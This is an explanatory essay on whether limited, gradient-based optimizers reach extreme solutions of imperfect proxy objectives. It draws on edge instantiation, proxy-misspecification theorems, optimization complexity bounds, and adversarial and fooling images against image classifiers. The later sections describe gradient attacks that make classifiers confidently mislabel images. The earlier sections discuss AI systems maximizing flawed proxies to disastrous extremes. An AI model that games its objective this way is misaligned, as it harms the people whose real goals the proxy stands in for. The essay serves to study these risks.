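# Gradient-based search and extreme inputs: does a large option space protect against extreme solutions?

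## Why might a very large set of options keep a limited optimizer from extreme solutions?

Optimization is the search for whatever scores highest or lowest on some measure, called the objective. An engineer optimizes a wing for low drag, and a developer trains a machine-learning model by adjusting its internal numbers until its errors on a set of examples are small. The option space is the set of all inputs, plans or designs that the search could in principle return. An optimizer, in the broad sense used in writing on AI risk, is any process that searches an option space for something that scores well on the objective.

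People can seldom write down everything they want, so most optimizers work on a proxy objective, a score that stands in for what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the example of websites that rank videos and posts. Designers may hope that users will spend their time well, but they can measure clicks and viewing time, so the software maximizes those, and the mismatch contributes to clickbait and misinformation. According to a long-standing argument about advanced AI, a powerful optimizer with an imperfect proxy will similarly settle on a strange, extreme, and possibly disastrous way of scoring well. One reply is that every real optimizer has a limited search, which will hardly ever find an extreme solution because the option space is so large and such solutions are rare in it. Whether this reply is right depends on how search works, and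 experiments on neural networks are directly relevant.

### Edge instantiation and the variables left out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, named the worry in *Edge instantiation* (2016). He hypothesized that for most goals anyone might formalize or teach to a machine, the highest-scoring solution lies at an edge of the option space and looks weird and extreme to people. It may not even look like an instance of the goal.

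Yudkowsky's example comes from Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile. The system would learn the goal from pictures of smiling people, and Hibbard hoped that pursuing it would make humans happy. Yudkowsky replied that the best solution by that measure is to fill all reachable space with microscopic smiling faces. If the score rises with the number of smiles and the supply of matter is finite, the highest score comes from the smallest faces that still count as faces. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from plain ambiguity, because maximizing the score pushes the size of the faces to a limit. If "smile" merely covered many things and a machine picked one at random, the pick might surprise people, but nothing would push it in a particular direction.

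Hibbard disagreed. In *Magical Categories*, another essay, Yudkowsky quotes his reply that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer of human expressions better than any living person, and that tiny molecular pictures would not fool it. Hibbard's solution is a better proxy, with no change to the search. He is right if the proxy is accurate enough for every option. Suppose the proxy score always differs from the true value by at most ε. Then the option with the highest proxy score has a true value at most 2ε below the best attainable, because the proxy can overrate that option by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. A proxy that is nearly right everywhere is therefore safe to maximize. But the option space includes things nobody has ever photographed, and high accuracy on ordinary faces doesn't show that the proxy is accurate for those.

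The untested regions matter because of a problem that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

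Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned the observation into a theorem. In their model, the attributes of the world that people value compete for limited resources, and a machine changes the world step by step to raise a proxy score that depends on only some of them. They prove that if this process converges, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and raise the score, so the process would not yet have converged.

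Their illustration is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, which reaches the limit and gives a total value of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the optimizer shifts resources towards them, the system passes through a state with 5 of everything, which gives the highest possible total value, 20. The optimizer continues because the proxy is still rising. If no attribute can fall below zero, it stops at about 7.07 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the other two. The total value is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

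In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) relay the criticism that the model covers only proxies that omit some attribute entirely, whereas a proxy might respond to every attribute and still be too simple. Their own work addresses wider classes of error. In one of their settings, the world has finitely many states, people consider none of them perfect, and the machine's values agree with human values on all but a given share of states. If that share allows even one state to be wrong, there is a "catastrophic" proxy, meaning that pursuing it brings expected human value down to its minimum as optimizing power grows without bound. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and four settings. The proxy matches human judgment on three settings and gives the top score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. The result shows that a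 test could let such a proxy through, but it gives no probability that training would produce one.

Both theorems also describe optimization taken to its limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the machine eventually brings the proxy to its highest attainable value, or arbitrarily close to it, and Cross and colleagues let optimizing power tend to infinity. One of the optimizers Cross and colleagues define starts from an initial distribution over states, multiplies the probability of each state by e raised to the power k times its score, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one; k is the optimizing power. With a trillion states that start out equally likely, one of which scores 1 and the rest 0, the top state has a chance of one in a trillion at k = 0 and about one half at k = 27.6. The definition doesn't specify how much time or computation it takes to raise k that far.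 A limited optimizer is protected from the top state if this takes roughly a trillion evaluations, but not if it takes a few hundred.

### The objection from the size of the option space

Yudkowsky accepts some of the objection's premises. He writes that edge instantiation is "much less severe for nonadvanced agents than advanced agents", and that a system's solutions may go from seeming normal to seeming extreme as it gains new strategic options or can search a wider range. A system that learned to value smiles might at first have only ordinary ways of making people happy, so it would appear to work as intended.

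In this account, a system can stay mild because an extreme solution is unavailable, as when a program cannot act outside a simulation, or because the solution is available but the search never finds it. A companion article, *Unforeseen maximum*, on Arbital, a website of explanations on AI alignment and mathematics, covers the first case. During development, a system has only a subset of the options it will have later, and the harmful maximum lies outside that subset. The article also describes a programmer who considers a short list of policies, judges the best-scoring one benign, and overlooks a better-scoring one that the machine's longer search includes. The objection concerns the second case, where the search does not reach an available extreme solution.

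The following version is a reconstruction, built from Yudkowsky's concession and from a familiar way of reasoning about large numbers.

1. Extreme solutions are a tiny fraction of a huge option space.
2. A bounded search, one with limited time and computing power, examines only a tiny fraction of that space.
3. So what it examines is mostly ordinary.
4. So it returns something ordinary.

The second premise is hard to dispute for any search that tries options one at a time. A plan with only 100 yes-or-no decisions has about 10<sup>30</sup> versions. A computer that checked a billion versions every second for the present age of the universe would cover about one in three thousand of them. Real plans, images and documents have far more than 100 independent parts.

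The argument also treats a large option space as a protection, whereas writers worried about AI tend to treat it as a danger. The essay *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, for example, points out that some possible future worlds are terrible yet pass whatever simple criteria people write down, so an unconstrained search could return one even without a malicious designer. The objector can accept that such worlds exist and reply that a search with modest resources has almost no chance of finding them.

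Step 4 requires a slightly stronger claim than step 3 provides. A search returns the highest-scoring option it has examined, so a single extreme option among a million ordinary ones is enough if it scores best. The objector therefore has to claim that a limited search will usually examine no extreme options. For random sampling, this is often true. If a fraction p of the space is extreme and the search draws n options independently, the chance of drawing at least one extreme option is at most n times p. If p is one in a trillion and n is one million, that chance is at most one in a million.

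### Sampling and climbing

The calculation holds for a search that samples options at random from the whole space, but most optimizers do not work that way.

A walker in thick fog wants to pitch a tent where the view will be good in the morning. The view is the true objective. The walker can't see it but carries an altimeter, and on the low hills where people usually camp, higher pitches have better views, so the walker uses height as a proxy. From any spot, the ground rises or falls at one rate towards the north and at another towards the east. These two rates make up the gradient. In general, a gradient is the list of rates at which a score changes as each input variable changes slightly. The walker takes a step in the steepest uphill direction, feels the slope again and takes another. This is a local search, which improves one candidate by small steps without surveying the whole option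 space. The climb may end on a summit that is much higher than any of the usual camping places and always in cloud. Nobody has checked whether higher places have better views at that height. Machine-learning researchers would call the summit out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which a model learned its task.

Suppose the map is a square 1,000 kilometres on a side, divided into a trillion one-metre squares, of which perhaps 100 make up the summit. Someone who picks a million squares at random has about one chance in ten thousand of including any part of the summit. A walker who starts 100 kilometres away, on ground that rises all the way, reaches it after roughly 100,000 paces and has stood on one square in ten million. The gap between random picking and walking uphill grows with the number of variables. With ten variables, each with a million settings, there are 10<sup>60</sup>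 options, but a searcher who crosses the full range of every variable once, one setting at a time, takes only ten million steps.

The walker satisfies premises 1 and 2 and still ends at an extreme. Step 3 fails because it treats the options a search examines as a random sample of the space. In a climb, each option depends on the score of the one before, so the later ones come from a steadily higher and less typical part of the map. Knowing how many options the walker has visited therefore gives very little information about which ones they were.

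The essayist SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, traces the same mistake to creationists who calculate the odds of a working protein assembling at random and conclude that evolution could not have found it. Evolution modifies proteins that already work, and selection keeps the improvements, so the question is whether there is a passable route from one working protein to another. Gyges writes that the size of the landscape does not matter, "only that the landscape is smooth enough" to allow movement uphill. Gyges finds the same flaw in a 2024 paper in which Iris van Rooij and coauthors claimed to prove that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. On Gyges's reading, the proof relies on the roughly 10<sup>270</sup> situations that can arise in a fifteen-minute conversation, and would also rule out phone autocorrect.

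Gyges directs most of the essay against Yudkowsky. If the size of a space doesn't show that a search will never find something good, then the vast number of possible minds doesn't show that developers will almost certainly build a hostile one. This criticism is strong against arguments that imagine a mind drawn at random from all possible minds, but much weaker against edge instantiation, which is a claim about where the highest scores lie. Someone could reject every argument from the number of possible minds and still expect that optimizing an imperfect proxy will lead to a strange solution.

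A more careful objection relies on how local search works instead of on random sampling. Local search stops at the first option that scores higher than all its near neighbors. If there are many low local peaks, a search that starts from an ordinary option will probably stop at another ordinary one, however high distant options score. If proxies for human goals are like that, limited optimizers would indeed tend to return ordinary solutions, but the cause would be the many local peaks and not the number of options. Scores might instead rise smoothly from ordinary options towards very odd ones, in which case a small search budget would offer little protection.

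Researchers can't work out how a proxy's score varies across options from the number of options alone, but they can test it when the proxy is a trained neural network. The network computes a score for any image or text it is given, and calculating the gradient of that score takes little compute. An experimenter can start from an ordinary photograph, follow the gradient toward higher scores, count the steps, and examine the resulting image.

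## How can a search reach an extreme without examining the options one by one?

A search that follows the gradient needs one slope for every input at each step. Many image classifiers take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so each step needs 150,528 slopes. Reverse-mode differentiation, which machine-learning researchers call backpropagation, finds them with far less computation than testing for each slope separately, which would take about 45 million evaluations of the score over a climb of 300 steps.

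### The cost of a slope in every direction

The obvious way to measure slopes is to nudge one input, recompute the score, and divide the change in the score by the size of the nudge. With n inputs, this takes n + 1 evaluations, one at the starting point and one for each input. Reverse mode avoids these repeated evaluations by using the steps of the program that computes the score. Each step is a simple operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, whose slope is easy to calculate.

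To compute the score (xy + z)² at x = 2, y = 3 and z = 1, a program computes u = xy = 6, then v = u + z = 7, then v² = 49. The backward pass starts from the score and works out how fast it changes with each earlier quantity. A small change in v changes the score by 2v = 14 times as much. Because v is the sum of u and z, the rate for each of them is also 14. Because u is x times y, a small change in x changes u by 3 times as much, so the rate for x is 14 × 3 = 42. Similarly, the rate for y is 14 × 2 = 28. A single backward pass gives the rates for x, y and z. It computes the rate for u once and uses it for both x and y, and in a large program this sharing saves a great deal of computation.

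*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work, states the general bound. Suppose a program computes a score in T elementary operations, each with a limited number of arguments and with slopes that are easy to compute. Then computing the score and its whole gradient takes at most C times T operations, where the constant C depends on which elementary operations the program may use, but not on the number of inputs. In the proof, the backward pass handles each link between an operation and one of its arguments once, with a fixed amount of computation, and the number of links is at most a fixed multiple of T.

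Gasnikov and colleagues credit the theorem to a 1984 paper by Kim, Nesterov and Cherkassky. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) traces the underlying method's many inventors back to the 1960s. Griewank rediscovered the method in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much computation as the function itself.

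The value of C depends on what one counts. For polynomials, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives Baur and Strassen's 1983 theorem that the smallest circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the gradient is at most five times the size of the smallest one that computes the polynomial. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts the usual multiple at about 4 to 5. Griewank quotes an estimate of 1.5 by the optimization researcher Phil Wolfe, who in 1982 called the figure of n + 1 a "common misconception". With a multiple of five, the gradient for the photograph takes as much computation as five evaluations, compared with 150,529 by nudging. If one evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, that is a twentieth of a second instead of 25 minutes.

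The method needs extra memory because the backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass. It also doesn't save computation in the same way for a program with many separate outputs, where the computation can grow in proportion to their number, but a search for a high score needs only one output. The method also requires access to the program. If the score comes from a physical measurement or from software the searcher can't inspect, the searcher has to estimate slopes by sampling.

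A gradient-based search gets far more information than the number of options it examines would suggest. Gasnikov and colleagues point out that evaluating a function yields one number, while computing its gradient yields n numbers, one for each variable, for about the same amount of computation. After one backward pass, a searcher can predict how any combination of sufficiently small changes will affect the score without trying any of them.

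### A linear score with 150,528 inputs

The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear score, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Let all 150,528 weights have the same size m, some positive and some negative, and let each input move up or down by e. Moving one input changes the score by em or −em, regardless of how the others move.

The gradient of this score is the list of weights. A searcher who follows its signs raises every input with a positive weight by e and lowers every other input by e. Each input then adds em, and the total gain is 150,528em. No permitted change does better, because every input contributes as much as it can. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* (Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin) gives the same calculation for weights of unequal size, where the gain is n times e times the average size of a weight. With enough inputs,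 a tiny change to each one adds up to a large change in the score.

The permitted changes form a box with 150,528 dimensions, and the best of them is a corner, where every input has moved as far as allowed. So for a linear score, Yudkowsky's claim that the highest-scoring solution lies at an edge of the option space is literally true. When e is small, the whole box lies close to the original photograph, and the altered picture may look the same as before. But the best signs do not depend on e. If each colour value can go anywhere in its range, the best image has every value at its minimum or maximum, so each pixel is one of eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow. That image looks nothing like a photograph, and one gradient is enough to find it.

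If the searcher picks the signs by tossing coins, each input adds em or −em with equal probability, so the average gain is zero. The variance for one input is e²m², and variances of independent terms add, so the total variance is 150,528e²m². The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 388em. The full gain is therefore about 388 standard deviations above the average. For n inputs of equal weight, it is √n standard deviations above the average.

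Drawing many random patterns and keeping the best helps little. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, such a sum comes out z or more standard deviations above average with probability at most e<sup>−z²/2</sup>, where e is here the base of natural logarithms. For z = 8 that is about 1.3 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. Among 10<sup>12</sup> random patterns, the chance that even one gains 8 or more standard deviations is therefore at most 1.3%, and 8 standard deviations are only 2.1% of the full gain. The best of the 10<sup>12</sup> will typically reach about 7 standard deviations, or 1.8% of the full gain. Doubling that would take roughly 10<sup>48</sup> patterns, because the best result grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

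There are 2<sup>150,528</sup> sign patterns, or about 10<sup>45,313</sup>. To reach half of the full gain, a pattern must have three quarters of its signs right, which is 194 standard deviations above average. Hoeffding's inequality, with an exponent of 150,528 / 8 = 18,816, puts the probability that a random pattern gets that many right below 10<sup>−8,171</sup>, so random sampling would never find one.

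Adding inputs widens the gap. The table compares the photograph with a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels and a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000.

| Inputs | Sign patterns | Full gain, in standard deviations | Typical best of 10<sup>12</sup> random patterns, as a share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10 | 68% |
| 150,528 | 10<sup>45,313</sup> | 388 | 1.8% |
| 3,000,000 | 10<sup>903,090</sup> | 1,732 | 0.4% |

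A search that uses the gradient reaches 100% in every row with a single backward pass. For this kind of score, enlarging the option space makes random sampling less effective but does not weaken gradient-based search.

Bastounis and colleagues explain the gap geometrically. In a space of many dimensions, two random directions are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular. In the example, a random sign pattern is typically within a fraction of a degree of perpendicular to the best one, so moving along it raises the score very little. They also cite other researchers' theorem that linear and quadratic classifiers withstand random changes better than the worst possible changes by a factor that grows with √n. They conclude that testing a system with random noise does not show how it will respond to changes that follow the gradient.

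The search in this example avoids checking every option mainly because of the form of the score, in which the right sign for each input doesn't depend on the signs of the others. Even without backpropagation, a searcher could nudge each input in turn and reach the same corner after 150,529 evaluations. Backpropagation can save at most those evaluations, a negligible number beside 10<sup>45,313</sup>.

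*Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, a lecture by Nesterov (2012), describes a problem in which someone has n stones of known whole-number weights and wants to divide them into two piles of equal weight. Each division is a pattern of plus and minus signs, as in the image example, but the weighted sum has to be zero instead of as large as possible. The right pile for one stone therefore depends on where all the others go. The problem is easy when the weights are small numbers, but in general it is NP-hard, which means that a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none. The image problem also has 2<sup>n</sup> options, so the number of options cannot explain why it is trivial and the stone problem is hard.

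### How many steps a climb needs

The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere. Most scores are curved, so a search has to recompute the gradient after every step, and the total computation depends on the number of steps as well as how much computation each step takes.

Suppose the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, and each step moves the searcher by 1/L times the gradient. The search stops when the gradient's length, or steepness, falls below a small number ε. Such a point is nearly stationary, meaning almost flat in every direction. If the slope stayed constant, a step along a gradient of length g would raise the score by g²/L, and curvature can reduce that gain by at most half. Until the search stops, each step therefore raises the score by at least ε²/(2L). The total gain cannot exceed Δ, the difference between the starting score and the highest possible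 score, so the search stops after at most 2LΔ/ε² steps.

*Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (2017) gives this bound and calls it "dimension-free" because it does not depend on the number of inputs. With L = 1, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 20,000 steps, whether there are ten inputs or ten million. According to *On the complexity of finding stationary points of smooth functions* (2022), no gradient-based method can improve on the 1/ε² dependence in the worst case in high dimensions.

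Guaranteeing a result close to the highest possible score can require far more evaluations. In his lecture, Nesterov considers scores that depend on n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and that change by at most K times the largest change in any single input. A method that uses only evaluations of the score needs at least (K/2ε)<sup>n</sup> of them to guarantee a result within ε of the best. For K = 2, ε = 0.01 and ten inputs, that is 10<sup>20</sup> evaluations. A computer making a billion evaluations per second would need more than 3,000 years, and each additional input would multiply the time by 100.

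The proof uses an imagined opponent who makes up the score as the search goes along. The box is divided into cells, 100 along each side, and the opponent answers "zero" to every query. If the searcher stops before testing every cell, the opponent can place a small peak in an untested one without contradicting any earlier answer. Gradients wouldn't help much, since the opponent can smooth the edges of the peak and report a gradient of zero everywhere else. *Convex Until Proven Guilty* (2017) cites Nemirovski and Yudin's 1983 book for an exponential bound that covers methods with gradients, and *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017) concludes that no dimension-free guarantee of near-optimality is possible for smooth functions in general. Nesterov calls the bound "very pessimistic" in *Nonlinear Optimization*, the opening chapter of his 2018 textbook.

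The exponential bound applies to a search that must come close to the best option on every possible score, including scores an opponent designs to defeat it. It doesn't prove that large option spaces protect against extremes, because a solution can be extreme without being the best, and nobody designs a proxy objective to hide its peaks. The bound of 2LΔ/ε² steps doesn't prove the opposite either, because it only guarantees reaching an almost flat place. That place may be an ordinary option close to the start, or even a saddle, which rises in some directions and falls in others, like a mountain pass. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) notes that a little random noise in the steps lets a search escape from saddles. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect that a climb on a smooth score will stop soon, probably at a local peak, but it doesn't predict how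 high or how strange that peak will be.

### Where a climb fails

On a plateau, the slope is zero, so it gives the search no direction to follow. Suppose a file opens only with the right key of 100 binary digits, and the score is 1 if it opens and 0 if it doesn't. A key with 99 correct digits scores 0, the same as one with 50, so the search can only guess among about 10<sup>30</sup> keys. In this case, the size of the option space gives the protection that the objection claims. Nesterov's hidden peak is a problem of the same kind.

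Some plateaus come from the choice of score and disappear when the searcher chooses a different one. An image classifier with two classes usually computes a raw score, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability p between 0 and 1. The slope of that conversion is p(1 − p), so when the classifier gives a class a probability of one in a million, the probability hardly responds to changes in the image. The raw score can still have a steep slope at the same image, so the searcher can avoid the plateau by climbing the raw score instead.

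Low local peaks stop a climb for a different reason. Suppose the walker in the fog is on a hill that rises one metre in every ten, and the ground also has waves ten metres long. If the waves rise less than about 16 centimetres above the average slope, the ground still goes up everywhere and the walker reaches the summit. If they are any higher, the ground dips after each wave, and a walker who takes only short uphill steps stops at the first crest. A slight change in roughness therefore decides whether the walker reaches the top, even though the size of the map is the same.

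A climb can gain a lot even on a landscape with a vast number of local peaks. Suppose that, for half of the inputs, the linear score now dips just beyond the starting value in the better direction, while its values at the corners of the box stay the same. A searcher who takes small steps leaves those inputs where they are and moves the other 75,264, half of the total, to their limits. This landscape has about 10<sup>22,656</sup> local peaks, and the climb doesn't find the best one. It still reaches half of the full gain, while a random sign pattern has a chance of less than 10<sup>−8,171</sup> of doing as well. If all the inputs had such dips, the climb would gain nothing. So someone who wants to rely on local peaks for protection needs to know where they are, not just how many there are.

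A search can also be very slow when there are no local optima to trap it. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* mentions the Chebyshev–Rosenbrock function, which has a single stationary point at the bottom of its valley. Methods that set each step's length by searching along a line need exponentially many steps to come near the bottom. This is compatible with the bound of 2LΔ/ε², because the function can be almost flat far from its lowest point.

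The bound can be misleading because L and Δ may grow with the number of inputs, n. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) analyses scores on a box where every input runs from 0 to 1 and L limits how fast both the score and its gradient can change. The step size and minimum gain per step in its proof imply that the search takes at most 16√n L²/ε² steps. This limit grows with √n because opposite corners of the box are √n apart, which gives the score more room to vary. For the photograph, √n is 388, a modest factor.

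L can be a much more serious problem. For a network with many layers, Bastounis and colleagues bound the sensitivity of the output by multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can magnify a small change. If each of 50 layers can double it, the bound is 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>, and a guarantee that involves the square of such a number is useless in practice. Many networks also contain operations such as "take the larger of z and zero", which have kinks where the gradient can jump, so the assumption of gradual change fails. Climbs on real networks may still be fast, because worst-case bounds often far exceed what happens in a typical run.

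### The hardness result of 2021

Fearnley and colleagues won a best-paper award in 2021 for a theorem that seems to support the objector more strongly. They proved that finding a point in a bounded region where gradient descent stops is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD ∩ PLS. Researchers know of no fast method for that class and have good reasons to doubt that one exists. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Discover Limits of Major Research Algorithm* reported the result as a limit on what users can expect from gradient descent.

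The theorem holds even when the region is a square, so a score with only two inputs can be this hard. The difficulty therefore comes from the demand for very high precision, not from a large number of dimensions. Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows moderately with the length of the problem's description, and a precision of 10<sup>−k</sup> takes only about k digits to write down. But the number of steps in gradient descent grows with 1/ε², so each further digit multiplies it by 100, and going from two digits to ten multiplies it by 10<sup>16</sup>. Fearnley and colleagues call the extreme precision "a necessary evil" in their proof, because at moderate precision, and with a moderate L, gradient descent solves the problem efficiently even in high dimension.

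A search rarely needs ten-digit precision to reach an extreme solution. In the linear example, the searcher needs only the sign of each slope to find the corner, and one who stopped 1% short of it would still have 99% of the full gain. An image with every colour value fully on or off is just as strange if those values change by a thousandth. The search's inability to locate the exact peak to ten decimal places therefore doesn't protect a designer from such an image.

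The theorem depends on how fine the precision is relative to L, so if the score has such sharp wrinkles that L is exponentially large, finding a stopping point can be hard even at everyday precision. An objection based on this would rest on the jaggedness of the score, not on the number of its inputs.

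## What do adversarial examples show, and how far out are they?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has optimized so that a model misjudges it. The best-known ones are photographs with changes too small to see. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a classifier labelled correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would produce it. Because finding the exact minimum is hard, they used L-BFGS, a gradient-based method, to minimize a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's error measured against the wrong label. They varied the weight until a small change produced the wrong label.

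The search succeeded on every image tested. It made AlexNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, label randomly chosen photographs as ostriches. Over 64 examples, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Random changes of that size do almost nothing. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits. Optimized changes averaging 0.058 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while random noise about five times as strong made it misread only 5% of the digits. With noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits, a classifier still got 51% right. They concluded that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit.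 If so, the pockets are as rare as the objection from option-space size requires, and a gradient-based search still found one next to every image.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step. They treated the classifier's error as linear near the image and moved every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. On MNIST, with a shift of a quarter of the brightness range, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. The shift is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, the one-step method produced an error rate of 87%. A shift about as large as the smallest bit of an 8-bit image changed the label of an ImageNet photograph from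 "panda" to "gibbon". *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, puts the error rate of one-step attacks on ImageNet at about 63 to 69%.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the smallest change that alters an image's label with the change needed in a random direction. With d inputs, the random change has to be about √d times as large, as in the linear example. They extended this relation to classifiers whose boundaries between labels curve only slightly and found that it closely matched measurements on state-of-the-art networks.

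They also considered a searcher who can use only m randomly chosen directions but can find the best combination of them. The factor then falls to √(d/m). If there are 1% as many directions as inputs, the searcher needs a change only ten times the minimum, which may still be hard to see. Restricting a search to a small random part of the option space therefore gives little protection. The good fit with real networks also suggests that the networks' boundaries are nearly flat around ordinary photographs, so local peaks are unlikely to stop a short climb there.

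### Images that resemble nothing

A fooling image is an image that people can't recognize but a classifier labels with high confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced such images with and without gradients. They used LeNet, which misclassified 0.94% of MNIST digits, and a version of AlexNet whose top label was wrong for 42.6% of ImageNet photographs.

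The gradient-based search started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise. It repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raised the probability of a chosen class, until that probability reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable.

Their other searches imitated evolution. The program kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class, randomly picked and altered one of them, and replaced the stored image in any class where the altered one scored higher. In one version, the alterations changed separate pixel values, starting from random static. In the other, they changed a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had used such networks to breed recognizable pictures by selecting the ones they liked, so this format did not rule out realistic results.

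| Network | What the alterations changed | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Separate pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Pattern-making network | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Separate pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Pattern-making network | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to get recognizable images, and they note that evolution might instead have stalled at local optima, much as the more careful version of the objection predicts. Their pixel-by-pixel search against AlexNet mostly failed, with only 45 of the 1,000 classes reaching 99% confidence. But the difficulty depended heavily on which changes the search could make to an image. When they changed how the search represented images but kept the same score, median confidence rose to about the level of natural photographs.

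The pattern-based images often contained fragments of the right object. A "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and a "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. These images faintly resemble Yudkowsky's microscopic smiling faces. An image can score well with only the features that distinguish its class from the others, without the rest of the object.

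Simpler networks could be fooled without evolution. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random static to a maxout network trained on digits. It assigned more than 50% probability to some digit in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8%. About 45% of these false digits were fives, and none were eights. To get a chosen class on CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues added one gradient step to random static. This worked on 75.3% of attempts, averaged over the ten classes, and on 24.7% for airplanes, the hardest class.

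These results cast doubt on the objection's first premise, that extreme solutions are a tiny fraction of the option space. A random grid of pixel values almost always looks like static, so ordinary photographs are rare among raw images. More than four in ten random grids receive a confident "five", so finding one requires no search. Static that scores highly as an "eight" may well be rare, as the premise requires, and the searcher needs the gradient to find it. Restricting the search to images from the pattern-making network made fooling AlexNet easier, which weakens the possible reply that real planners choose among sensible building blocks, not random pixels.

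### Two senses of distance

We can measure how far an image is from ordinary ones by adding up how much its pixels differ from those of a photograph, or by estimating how likely a camera would be to produce it. The altered panda is very close to a photograph by the first measure but out-of-distribution by the second, because no camera is likely to change 150,000 colour values in exactly the directions that mislead a particular network. A fooling image is far away by both measures. Nguyen and colleagues draw a similar contrast between images just across a class boundary from a photograph and images deep inside a region that the classifier assigns to a class, with no training image nearby.

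Edge instantiation requires distance in both senses, because it predicts that the best-scoring solution will look extreme to people. Someone who asks for a picture of a gibbon and gets the altered panda has the wrong animal in an ordinary-looking picture. The searches that produced small perturbations also penalized or limited the size of the change, so they could not have gone far. Small perturbations are therefore weaker evidence for edge instantiation than the fooling images are.

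Adversarial examples do show that a proxy can be accurate on ordinary options and badly wrong a very short distance away, and that a search using little compute can find such errors. This weakens the natural safeguard of letting an optimizer choose only options close to familiar ones. That restriction protects people if the proxy changes slowly compared with what they value, but these classifiers' label changes from "panda" to "gibbon" while the true answer stays the same.

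Fooling images fit the prediction better, but their starting points limit what they prove. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average image, random static or simple patterns, none of which looks like a photograph, and showed that strange, high-scoring images are easy to reach from there. A search that starts from an ordinary photograph and stops at 99.99% confidence may well stop near it, because the small-perturbation experiments show that high-confidence mistakes are close to photographs too.

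Whether such a search would go further if nothing stopped it depends on how the score changes beyond the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by moving an image of a handwritten 4 along the direction given by the signs of the gradient and recording the network's raw scores for all ten digits. The scores changed almost linearly, the wrong labels stayed stable over a wide range, and the predictions became very extreme as the image stopped resembling a digit. A search maximizing the raw score along that line could have kept raising it by moving further out. The result illustrates this possibility for one image and one network, but doesn't show how common it is.

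The evolved ImageNet images show that strange options can match ordinary ones on this proxy, but not that they score higher. Their median confidence was about the same as that of natural images. Probabilities stop at 1, and AlexNet gives some real photographs very high confidence too. Testing whether strange options score best requires a score without a ceiling, such as the activity of a single unit in a network.

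### Competing explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. Developers prefer networks built from nearly linear parts because they are easier to train, but in such a network many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. Their explanation implies that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than tiny pockets, because any large enough move with a component along the gradient produces one. It also explains why different networks make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a simple linear classifier both misread an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

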